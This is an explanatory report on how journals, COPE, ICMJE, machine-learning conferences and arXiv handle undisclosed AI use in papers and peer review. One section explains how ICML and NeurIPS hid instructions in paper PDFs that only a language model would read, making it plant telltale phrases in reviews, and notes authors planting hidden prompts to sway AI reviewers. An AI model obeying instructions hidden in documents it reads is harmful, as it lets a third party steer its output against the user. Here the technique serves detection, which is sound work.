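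A bigger problem is that He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. They count a journal that adopted one in December 2024 as having a policy even for papers it published in 2023. Papers also take months to get from submission to print, so a recent policy would have had little time to affect published papers. He and Bu acknowledge both points and write that their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective. A stronger study would compare the change at each journal after it adopted a policy with the change over the same period at journals that had not yet adopted one. Even then, editors who were already receiving a lot of AI text may have been the quickest to write policies, which could hide a real effect.

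Even with better data, growth in AI writing would not in itself show that authors are breaking the rules. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing, so an author who has a chatbot rewrite every paragraph complies fully by disclosing it. Only 27 journals banned AI use, too few for He and Bu to analyse separately.

The low disclosure rate is much stronger evidence of failure, because disclosure is what most of these journals ask for. About two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy. Since about 70% of journals had one, authors don't seem to have disclosed more often where a rule required it. This comparison is rough, because journals with policies may publish more or fewer papers than the rest.

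### What authors tell editors

Authors disclose more when a journal asks them directly. The BMJ Group has required authors to declare and describe their use of AI at submission since April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals. An earlier conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reports that 87% of those who disclosed had used AI to improve their writing, and that disclosure did not vary with a journal's impact factor or acceptance rate.

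The JAMA Network began asking authors and reviewers about AI in 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted declarations in 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the network's 13 journals. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. In a 2026 research letter, they extended the count to October 2025 and more than 105,000 manuscripts, and found an overall rate of 3.3%. In a later reply to a reader, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, they wrote that the rate had reached up to 6%.

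These rates are dozens of times higher than He and Bu's 0.1%, partly because the studies counted different things. BMJ and JAMA editors asked about every kind of AI use, including data analysis, and saw answers that readers may never see.

Perlis and colleagues found that 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open* declared AI use. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles that the same journal published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15 (0.2%) disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. Their period starts before ChatGPT and they counted only help with writing, which explains some of the gap. Still, a twentyfold difference suggests that counts based on published papers miss much of what authors tell editors.

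Wolfrath and colleagues also ran the articles through Originality.AI, a commercial detector, which flagged 11.3% of those from March 2025 as more than 10% AI-written. Of the 195 articles it flagged over the whole period, six disclosed AI use. The detector is unreliable. It flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were common, and it missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use, though some of those may have involved only light use.

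Two smaller counts fall between these extremes. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found two disclosures. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) covered more than 2,000 articles, about 2.5% of which had a disclosure statement. In most of these statements, the authors named the tool and accepted responsibility but gave little detail about how they had used it.

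| Study | What it counted | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, many fields | From 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | 200 computer science preprints | February 2024 | 1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
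| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

Even the highest of these rates is well below actual use. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who has used AI once counts as a user but may have submitted several papers without it. Holzwarth and colleagues provide a better comparison because they estimate use per paper. They estimate that AI was used in 52% of biomedical papers in 2024, the year of the BMJ study. If the rate was similar for BMJ submissions, about one in nine author teams that used AI disclosed it.

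Peer reviewers disclosed AI use even less often. The highest rate at any JAMA Network journal was 0.9%, and Perlis and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the network's guidance forbids reviewers from using AI. Reviewers who disclose it are admitting to a violation, so the low rate is very weak evidence of how many use it.

### Why authors keep quiet

Many authors don't know what they are supposed to disclose. Heaton reported that in the Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about this and only 36% kept records of their AI use. One respondent made sure their AI use was "undetectable" because they weren't sure what to disclose. Perlis and colleagues also think authors differ over which uses need a declaration.

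Poor records matter because people quickly forget what a model contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas, sometimes with AI help. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, and made the most mistakes when they had mixed their work with the AI's. A paper can take a year or more to write, so some incomplete disclosures are probably honest errors.

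Fear of how others will react is another reason not to disclose. In the Oxford survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make people think less of their work. This worry has some basis, since Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which observers rated employees who used AI help as less competent and less motivated than those who got help from people.

Journals do little to reassure authors that reviewers won't hold a disclosure against them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* reviewed 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies and found a gap in their guidance to reviewers on how to treat a disclosure. When JAMA updated its guidance in August 2026 to specify what authors may do and what they must disclose, RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, noted that some authors had not disclosed their AI use for fear of biased editorial review.

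Authors who don't disclose AI use, by contrast, risk almost nothing, because editors can rarely prove it. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals in He and Bu's sample that allow AI without disclosure, says it doesn't ask authors about AI because its editorial office can't screen for it consistently. Most other journals have rules on AI use but can't check whether authors follow them, which puts those who do at a disadvantage.

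Opinions differ on how harshly to judge authors who don't disclose their AI use. He and Bu describe them as taking a "cautious approach" while norms are unsettled. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, compared non-disclosure to hiding a conflict of interest in an interview for Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, and said, "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn also blamed publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary.

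Glynn's word fits some cases much better than others. An author who had a chatbot draft the discussion section and then answers "no" to a direct question has lied, but one who had it fix the grammar may have followed the rule if the journal exempts light editing. Confusion about the rules can't fully explain the low disclosure rate, because the BMJ Group asked every author and only 5.7% said yes. Fear and the low risk of being caught probably explain much of the rest, but none of these studies measures how much each reason contributes.

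### Making disclosure easier

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built an online form called DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research). Authors answer questions about where they used AI in the research and the writing, and the form turns their answers into a statement for the paper. They don't have to guess at the wording, and the questions remind them of uses they might have left out. To design the form, the team studied 100 recent papers and the policies of 11 publishers, and worked with 11 academics.

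They then asked 31 authors to write one disclosure statement without the form and another with it. The statements from DAISY were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the team's criteria for completeness. Authors liked them best when they could edit the text. Authors were no less comfortable with these statements than with their own, though the team had expected that a fuller account might make them uneasy.

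The trial was small, and everyone in it had agreed to write a statement, so it shows that a form can improve disclosures but not that it would persuade an author who would otherwise say nothing. Researchers are also working on a global reporting standard for AI use, which could reduce the confusion caused by every journal having its own rule. Neither a form nor a standard would make undisclosed use easier to detect or give an author who fears a hostile reviewer less reason to keep quiet. Editors could address that fear by withholding AI statements from reviewers until they have submitted their reports, but reviewers would then assess the work without knowing what a model had contributed.

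## How do COPE and ICMJE enforce their standards?

A journal that catches an author breaking its AI rules can reject the paper. COPE and ICMJE, which write standards for journals, have much less power over a journal that ignores them. COPE can expel a member, but it treats expulsion as a last resort and does not appear to publish how often it has expelled one. ICMJE does not certify journals, and in 2025 it stopped keeping its list of those that claimed to follow its Recommendations.

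### COPE's changing codes

British medical editors founded COPE in 1997 as a forum for discussing ethical problems. According to COPE's own history, eight people wrote its first guidelines after a meeting in April 1999. In 2004 Richard Smith, who chaired COPE and edited the *BMJ*, drafted a Code of Conduct for Editors with Pritpal Tamber and Jeremy Theobald.

COPE later added best-practice guidelines and a separate code for publishers. Angela Cochran, a journal publisher writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, noted that the code for editors mixed requirements with aspirations. Some items were specific, such as an instruction to follow COPE's flowchart on complaints. Others were open to interpretation, such as a duty to strive for fair and timely peer review.

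In 2017 COPE replaced the code with the Core Practices, a much shorter document with ten headings. COPE explained in *Why the Code of Conduct for Journal Editors was replaced* that critics had found the code too specific in some areas and not specific enough in others. COPE also thought the name was misleading, because people took "Code of Conduct" to mean something "quasi legal" and COPE has no statutory or regulatory powers.

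Around the same time, COPE published a policy on expelling members. It had always been able to expel them but had never set out how. Cochran objected that COPE had just made its rules vaguer, when an organisation drawing attention to expulsion should make them clearer. She worked in civil engineering publishing, where a standard states what engineers must do and a manual of practice only advises them. She thought COPE's guidance had always been like a manual, and its new policy felt like "the threat of a bite with no teeth". COPE replied in the comments that it did not want to become an oversight group or override its members' autonomy, but did want some assurance that they shared the same ethical values.

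Cochran was right about the main problem. Trustees can't fairly expel a journal for breaking a rule unless the journal could have known what the rule required.

COPE retired its Core Practices in 2024 and introduced a mandatory Code of Conduct in July 2026. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, told The Scholarly Kitchen that members had found the Core Practices neither clear nor specific enough. Alongside the code, COPE issued a set of Core Principles as a starting point for problems that its detailed guidance does not cover.

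The two-year gap was awkward because, for a time, COPE's main condition of membership seems to have rested on the Core Practices, which it had withdrawn. Under the regulations that COPE adopted in 2021, every member agreed to comply with the Core Practices as a condition of joining. The trustees were still waiting to approve a revision of those regulations in September 2025, when they signed COPE's *Trustees Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

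Parts of the new code are still vague, such as the requirements that members uphold COPE's reputation and "actively promote" diversity and accessibility. Ridgway said COPE would look for good-faith effort on diversity and would usually begin with support, but could still act against clear disregard.

The code has no separate provision on AI, and Ridgway said this was deliberate "in a sense". COPE expects to handle AI through the Core Principles, such as transparency and accountability, with more detailed guidance where members need it. AI tools and AI detectors are changing so fast that COPE feared any specific reference would be out of date by publication. Journals also differ in how much AI use they accept. COPE has since given one of its vice-chairs, Tim Kersjes, responsibility for AI.

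These are good reasons to leave out rules on detection software or copy-editing. They are weaker reasons to leave out a rule on AI authorship, because COPE's position on it has not changed since February 2023 and nearly all publishers agree. A one-line ban in the code would probably not have needed revision. Without one, someone who complains that a member journal credited a chatbot as an author has to argue from a general principle or from COPE's separate position statement.

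### From complaint to expulsion

COPE set up a complaints process in 2010. COPE later acknowledged that the subcommittee in charge had struggled because its remit was unclear, people misunderstood COPE's role, and there was no defined way to enforce anything. In November 2017 the trustees agreed to replace it with a Facilitation and Integrity subcommittee, whose main job is to help the two sides resolve a dispute. They also adopted a sanctions policy. Together, the complaints procedure and the process in COPE (2019) work like this:

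1. **Complaint.** Someone submits a concern about a member journal or publisher. A Facilitation and Integrity Officer reviews it first. COPE does not take cases that are already in legal proceedings, and it asks the complainant not to discuss the matter on social media or blogs while the review is open.
2. **Facilitation.** COPE asks the member to respond to each point and updates the complainant every four weeks. At the end, both sides receive a written summary with advice.
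3. **Referral.** The subcommittee can refer a member to the Trustee Board if the member resists correcting a problem, repeatedly acts unethically or refuses to engage with COPE.
4. **Trustee review.** Three trustees who took no part in the earlier case and have no conflict of interest examine the referral. They can recommend no sanction, an informal step such as a letter of caution, education or probation, or expulsion. The full board can accept their recommendation or vote for something else.
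5. **Private notice.** The first sanction is usually a confidential letter to both the journal and its publisher. In it, COPE describes the failings, the changes it wants and what may happen next.
6. **Probation.** COPE puts the membership on probation for a set period while the subcommittee monitors the member's progress. If the member does not improve, the trustees vote on further sanctions.
7. **Expulsion.** The board tells the member that it proposes to expel it, hears its arguments in writing or in person, and votes at a later meeting. COPE then removes the journal from its website.

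COPE may depart from this order. In 2019 it had not decided how long an expelled member should wait before reapplying. A note in the plan reads "5 years? 10?" and suggests that readmission require a two-thirds vote of the trustees.

The process protects the accused member fairly well. The member usually gets a warning and a chance to improve, and it can argue against expulsion before the final vote. But it makes that argument to the full board, which has already approved the recommendation to expel it. The complainant has no set role once the case reaches the trustees.

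COPE argues against expelling members, its heaviest penalty, because its mission is to educate editors and publishers. Once it expels a member, it loses any influence over that member's behavior. Nancy Chescheir, then COPE's vice-chair, repeated this argument in her report to COPE members on a strategy meeting in October 2022. She added that COPE cannot "force" a member to take a particular course of action.

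The argument is sound for a journal that wants to improve. But under COPE's own criteria, the members that reach the trustees are those that resist correction, keep offending or refuse to engage, and COPE already has little influence over them. The argument also leaves out that a public expulsion would warn authors about the journal and give other members a reason to take the rules seriously.

COPE is much stricter about whom it admits. Chescheir reported that it rejected about 80% of applications, and that some applicants seemed to want membership for the legitimacy it would give them, without intending to follow COPE's guidance. She worried about this strictness because many of the rejected journals came from outside the UK, Europe and North America.

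After admitting a journal, COPE relies mostly on people reporting problems. It also offers a journal audit that members can use to check their own practices, according to its *Trustees Report and Financial Statements* (2022). A journal that lowers its standards after joining therefore runs little risk until somebody complains.

### No public count of sanctions

By September 2025, COPE listed 14,813 members. One freelance officer administered the complaints about them. COPE's income in 2024 was £638,162, or about £43 per member, and it spent more than a quarter of its budget that year on its website. With these resources, COPE could not audit its members regularly.

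COPE did not give the number of complaints or sanctions in its trustees' reports for 2022 and 2024. In a December 2023 newsletter, it listed the year's most common subjects of complaint (the handling of retractions, the integrity of published work and errors in articles), also without totals (COPE, 2023). It has occasionally disclosed how a case ended. In University Affairs' *How to COPE with issues in publication ethics*, COPE said that two of its members had appeared on Beall's List, a well-known list of suspected predatory journals and publishers, and that it had kept both as members after looking into them in detail.

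There appears to be no public count of COPE's sanctions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether COPE has rarely needed to punish members, has punished them privately, or has avoided punishing them. Comparing old and new membership lists wouldn't settle the question, because journals can also drop off the list by resigning or not paying their fees.

COPE could publish totals without naming anyone. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society that publishes journals and conference proceedings, does this for complaints about its own publications. In ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, it reports 376 complaints for the fiscal years 2017 to 2025:

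| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Dismissed as out of scope or lacking evidence | 95 |
| Resolved, violation found | 115 |
| Resolved, no violation found | 68 |
| Not yet resolved | 98 |

ACM also describes sample cases anonymously. In one, students used AI tools to make a list of citations for a conference paper and did not check it. The conference desk-rejected the paper, and ACM barred the professor who had failed to supervise them from contributing to any of its venues for a year.

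The comparison is a little unfair to COPE, because ACM owns the publications it polices and can refuse a person's work, while COPE deals with independent journals that can leave. That difference affects how severely each can punish, but it doesn't prevent COPE from counting its cases. ACM's figures are useful even where they are unflattering, such as the figure showing that more than a third of the complaints it took up were still open.

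### The critics' case

The historian Alan MacEachern described two dealings with COPE in University Affairs' *A failure to COPE*. In the first, a journal accepted his essay and then pulled it. The publisher told him it would take the dispute to COPE and that, as a COPE member, it was "bound by their guidelines and suggested remedies". MacEachern then learned that COPE's advice was not binding. He also had no standing in the case, so he never saw how the publisher had described the dispute or what COPE had advised. COPE would not confirm that the publisher had contacted it.

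The publisher eventually told MacEachern that, on the advice of COPE and its lawyers, the journal had to publish the essay, and it did. MacEachern believed the journal had then broken the terms of the settlement, so he complained to COPE himself. He had 500 words to make his case, and nobody on the subcommittee ever contacted him. When the publisher ignored a request for details, COPE would not tell him whether the publisher had replied separately. After seven months, COPE sided with its member. MacEachern said COPE got one issue factually wrong and declined to consider another because it concerned copyright, although the code he had to cite in his complaint covered copyright.

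MacEachern warned of "ethics laundering". A publisher can say that it follows COPE's code, promise to consult COPE when challenged, ignore the advice, and still claim COPE's approval, because COPE keeps its communications with members confidential. He also thought that funding by members gave COPE a permanent conflict of interest. At the time, the largest publishers paid £54,579 a year. COPE's total income in 2020 was about £450,000, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*, so a fee of that size would have supplied roughly an eighth of it.

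Daniel Kulp, then COPE's treasurer, replied below the article that COPE does not sell memberships, since it assesses applicants against published principles and can sanction members that stop following them. Its advice is not binding, and the final decision rests with the editor or publisher. He acknowledged frustrations with the old complaints process and pointed to the changes of November 2017. He said COPE remained focused on education despite pressure to act as a regulator.

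MacEachern's article gives one side of a dispute whose details he chose to leave out, so readers can't judge whether COPE reached the right decision. His description of the procedure is more reliable, since Kulp did not dispute it. MacEachern welcomed several changes, including the four-weekly updates and the power to recommend sanctions. But he pointed out that a member could still tell COPE things that the complainant could not see or answer. He then asked how often COPE sided with complainants, how often members complied, and whether COPE had ever sanctioned anyone for not complying, but nobody from COPE answered him in that discussion.

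COPE's secrecy is a stronger reason to criticise it than its funding. MacEachern offered no evidence that COPE had favoured a member because of its fees, and an organisation that rejects four applicants in five is willing to turn away some money. But COPE may be more reluctant to expel a large publisher. Its trustees list litigation and the loss of subscription income among the charity's main risks, and expelling a publisher with hundreds of journals could lead to both. If COPE published its outcomes, outsiders could check whether it treats large and small members alike.

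COPE's reply that it is an educational body is accurate, and it has said so for years. Its trustees also rate the risk of litigation as low to medium because COPE does not adjudicate, which is a practical advantage. But the reply doesn't fully answer MacEachern, whose publisher had used its COPE membership to reassure him that it was answerable to someone. Authors who see the COPE logo may easily conclude that a publisher is answerable in the same way.

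Some editors don't consider themselves bound by COPE's standards. A former editor of sociology journals, commenting on Cochran's article in The Scholarly Kitchen, recalled making clear that the journals would take the standards into account but not be bound by them, even after their publishers had joined COPE. Publishers sign up many journals at once, so a journal can be a member even if its editor never agreed to the rules.

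COPE has been reviewing its complaints process since January 2023. The trustees expected a new version by the end of 2025, but COPE was still revising the process in August 2026. Ridgway told The Scholarly Kitchen that COPE would link membership more explicitly to compliance with the new code and introduce "a more robust process for review" and follow-up.

### ICMJE's unverified list

COPE at least screens applicants, but ICMJE had no comparable check for its list of journals that said they followed its Recommendations. The blog For Better Science (2015) noted that the request form seemed to let any journal add itself. In reply to the blog's question about the Swiss publisher Frontiers, ICMJE's secretary, Darren Taichman, wrote that the committee "does not collect fees from or certify anyone" and that Frontiers was not a member. ICMJE therefore knew the list's limits ten years before discontinuing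 it.

A list like this lets journals that break a standard benefit from the reputation of those that follow it. Every false entry makes the list less useful to both authors and honest journals. ICMJE's disclaimer that a listing was not a certification probably helped little, since an author who saw a journal on ICMJE's list might not check any further.

To keep the list, ICMJE would have had to check the journals on it, which takes money and staff. COPE employs a full-time administrator to process applications and has a subcommittee to assess them, yet it still examines journals mainly when they apply. Ending the list was a sensible choice for a committee whose members fund their own work, and it removed ICMJE's apparent endorsement from journals that didn't deserve it. But any journal can still state on its own website that it follows the Recommendations. ICMJE's real power is its members'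 control over what their own journals publish. They used that control to make registration of clinical trials a condition of publication.

### Asking journals to report on themselves

The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*, advises journals to publish an AI policy, monitor whether people follow it, and report regularly on adherence and any breaches. The policy should also explain how to raise a concern, what the consequences of a breach are, and how to appeal.

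Regular reports would give authors and readers figures that neither COPE nor ICMJE provides. The *BMJ* and JAMA Network studies of author declarations are only a partial model, because they counted the AI use that authors disclosed, not breaches of the rules. Journals also can't count undisclosed use that they fail to detect. Honest reporting may hurt a journal's reputation, since a journal that looks hard for violations and publishes what it finds will seem worse than one that never looks. EASE can't make journals report, and those with poor records have the least reason to do so voluntarily.

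EASE acknowledges some of these limits, noting that bans on AI in peer review are hard to implement and that the consequences of breaking them are unclear. If an editor ignores an author's concern about AI, EASE suggests that the author go to the publisher or society, and then to COPE or the STM Integrity Hub, a service run by the publishers' trade association. COPE can review how the journal handled the concern, but it will not investigate whether anyone broke the journal's AI rules.

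## What happened when conferences and arXiv imposed penalties?

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, three large machine-learning conferences and arXiv punished researchers for breaking their rules on AI use. Unlike COPE, which can only expel a journal, these organisations control access to venues that researchers need, and they could act without anyone else's cooperation. The quality of their evidence varied widely and largely determined how well their penalties withstood criticism.

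### Marked papers at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) surveyed its community twice in November 2025 about AI in peer review and found no agreement. Some authors didn't want anyone to feed their unpublished papers to a chatbot, while some reviewers wanted to use one. The organisers therefore wrote two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model that kept the paper private to help them understand the paper or polish their review, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

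Reviewers told ICML which policy they preferred, and authors said whether they required Policy A for their paper. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for every paper they reviewed. Anyone whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to review under it. ICML warned that it could desk-reject the submissions of reviewers who broke their assigned policy.

The results came out in March 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, showed AI use by reviewers under Policy A. The 506 people who wrote them had all either chosen that policy or said they would accept either one. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning that a submission had named them as the person who would review other papers in return. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions.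 The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML had no paper to reject on their account. (The first version of the organisers' post wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.)

ICML also deleted the 795 reviews. It removed 51 people from the reviewer pool and deleted all of their reviews because more than half of each person's reviews showed AI use.

### Why false accusations were improbable

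ICML's organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both phrases in the review. A person would not see the instruction, but a language model would read it. The organisers flagged any review of that paper that contained both phrases. They did not use a program that judges whether text sounds like AI.

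A reviewer who had never used a chatbot could in principle write the two phrases by chance, but the odds are tiny:

1. The dictionary contains 170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 possible pairs, or about 14 billion.
2. Suppose a human review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. Those ten make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs.
3. The chance that one of the 45 is the pair hidden in that particular paper is 45 in 14 billion, or about 3 in a billion.
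4. Across roughly 80,000 reviews, the expected number of accidental matches is about 0.00025. ICML would have to run a conference of this size about 4,000 times to expect one.

The organisers calculated a 0.0001 chance of even one false flag, counting only the reviews under Policy A. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

This evidence is strong because the organisers chose the phrases at random. A detector that looks for typical AI wording is more likely to wrongly flag someone who naturally writes like a chatbot, but that person has no particular reason to use the two phrases assigned to one paper.

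A match shows only that a reviewer used a language model at some point in writing the review. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. They didn't need to, because ICML took action only under Policy A, which banned any use. A match would have been much harder to interpret under Policy B, which let reviewers ask a model to polish their text.

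The method finds only careless violations, mostly by reviewers who gave a chatbot the PDF and pasted its answer into the review form. The 1% is therefore a minimum. Hundreds of reviewers left the evidence in their reviews even though people knew about the hidden instructions for almost the entire review period.

The penalty was harsh on co-authors, who may have had no part in the violation. ICML rejected their papers regardless of merit, including some that already had a full set of reviews. The rules kept each reviewer's assigned policy hidden from everyone else, so co-authors could learn it only by asking. Other authors lost reviews of their papers, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, had to look for replacements.

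Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference also collects the names of people who have violated its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences or journals that ask. This makes it harder for violators to go unnoticed elsewhere.

### The objection about trust

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used a similar method for its December 2026 meeting. Its main rule, unlike ICML's, applied to every reviewer. The NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from sharing anything about a submission with a language model that the conference has not approved. They may still use chatbots for background research.

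Some reviewers objected when they found the hidden instructions. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on, and that organisers could not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating reviewers as suspects. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems. She said people blame reviewers too much because they are the most visible part of the process.

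Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, replied that the method was workable and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. He said they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. His account of the support is only an impression, and he is hardly neutral because he led the ICML effort. But he has a point about trust, because authors submit unpublished work on the understanding that a person will read it, and a reviewer who passes the job to a chatbot breaks that trust. ICML's organisers defended their penalties on the same grounds.

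Auer's objection is more convincing against secrecy than against checking for AI use. Reviewers who know that a conference checks are in much the same position as authors who know that a journal screens for plagiarism. ICML also punished reviewers under a policy that each of them had agreed to. A reviewer who finds an unexplained trap in a document has more reason to feel deceived.

The secrecy also misled one reviewer, Auer, who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to influence the review. He withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit. He warned that other reviewers might be rejecting papers for the same reason.

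The mistake was understandable, because conferences had taught reviewers to treat hidden prompts as cheating by authors. ICML can reject every paper by an author who plants one, even if the co-authors knew nothing about it. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, treats such a prompt as attempted collusion.

The NeurIPS committee said it was replying to every reviewer who noticed a prompt and telling them not to penalise the paper. This protects authors only if reviewers report what they find. A notice to all reviewers would have protected authors better, but the committee said it could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. ICML found hundreds of violations even after its method had become public, which suggests that a general notice would have made the NeurIPS prompts only a little less effective.

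Atito said she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If all five contained the same phrases, the calculation for ICML doesn't apply to NeurIPS, because that calculation assumes a new random pair of phrases for each paper. The examples The Transmitter quoted are also ordinary academic wording that a human reviewer could easily write. NeurIPS may have used other safeguards, but outsiders can't assess them while the committee keeps the details secret.

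### Invented references at ICLR

ICLR tried to enforce broader rules. Before its 2026 conference, it required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the model's output. It named desk rejection as a possible penalty for breaking either rule.

A scan of the reviews in late 2025 suggested that many reviewers had ignored this. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the scan classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The papers looked better, with 9% containing more than 50% AI text.

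ICLR responded that it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it, and papers with invented references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims could also have their own papers rejected. The organisers would use detection software to find suspicious cases but would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence.

For papers, they found that evidence mainly in the reference lists. ICLR (2026) described the process in a retrospective. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people examined a paper before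 ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but an organiser who wants to punish undisclosed AI use has to prove that the author used AI and used it extensively enough to matter.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 of roughly 19,500 submissions. This total covers all procedural and content violations, and the organisers said only that invented references partly explained why it was high. They had earlier promised a transparent update on rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers, but the total falls well short of that because it doesn't separate violations of the AI rules from other violations.

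ICLR was much more lenient with reviewers. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could take this into account when judging whether a review was poor. ICLR said it would remove reviewers from future pools if area chairs repeatedly flagged their work as low-quality. It did not report rejecting any papers as a penalty for AI-written reviews. If the 21% estimate was roughly right, about 16,000 reviews were fully AI-generated, so most of the reviewers who submitted them probably faced no penalty.

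This restraint was reasonable given the evidence. The organisers did not want to punish someone who had used a model to improve the wording of a sound review, and detectors can't establish whose judgement a review expresses. But the restraint left the disclosure rule for reviewers largely unenforced.

### A detector as evidence

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, which publishes arguments rather than new experiments, were willing to rely on an AI-text detector. They required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

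The chairs checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. In the first run, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The chairs then switched to shorter passages of about 100 words, which made the program less likely to exaggerate the extent of AI use but also more likely to miss it. NeurIPS (2026) announced the outcome:

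| Evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 90% | Rejection without an ordinary appeal | 77 |
| Score of at least 80%, and an author had another rejected paper or several solo papers, at least one of them above 80% | Rejection without an ordinary appeal | 79 |
| Score of at least 50%, and the authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejection without an ordinary appeal | 22 |
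| Score from 80% to 90%, with no other evidence | Rejection unless the authors could prove compliance | 123 |

The first three groups together contained 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. Authors in the last group had until 15 June to produce a version history showing that they had developed the substance of the paper before using AI and that people had checked the result.

The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers written before ChatGPT existed, from a 2022 conference with a similar style of writing, and none scored as high as 50%. They also tried different kinds of AI help on ten short passages. Pangram flagged none of the passages with clearly permitted help, such as proofreading, and flagged those with clearly forbidden help. The complaint that the chairs hadn't tested the detector on the right kind of writing, which AI Productivity's *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to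 Reject Papers Without Validating It* attributed to a researcher named S. Berezin, is therefore overstated.

These tests provide much weaker protection against false accusations than ICML's random phrases. Even with no errors in 159 papers, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%, which would mean up to 18 false accusations if people had written all 969 papers. Pangram's internal and external audits reported a rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one false accusation. Even one would be thousands of times the expected number of accidental matches at ICML.

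The rule was also less clear. The chairs classed heavy line editing and translation as borderline, so an author who wrote a paper in Portuguese and had a model translate it may or may not have complied. The detector's result can be evidence that a model produced the final wording, but not that it produced the ideas. The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because they thought reviewers should not have to sort out such cases. That would be fairer if authors had known what records to keep, and most researchers in the Oxford survey kept none.

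The lower threshold for authors who denied or failed to declare AI use was a good idea because it gave honest disclosure some practical value, which most journals' rules don't.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv does not forbid authors to write with AI as long as they report significant use. The penalty that Thomas Dietterich (2026), the computer scientist who chairs its computer science section, announced on 14 May 2026 is for authors who fail to check the output. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this. His examples were invented references and comments that a chatbot had left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with real experimental numbers. An author who missed something so obvious, he argued, can't be trusted on the rest of the paper.

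arXiv bans such authors for one year. Afterwards, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already punished violations of its code of conduct but had only recently standardised its sanctions for inappropriate AI use. It was publicising them as a deterrent.

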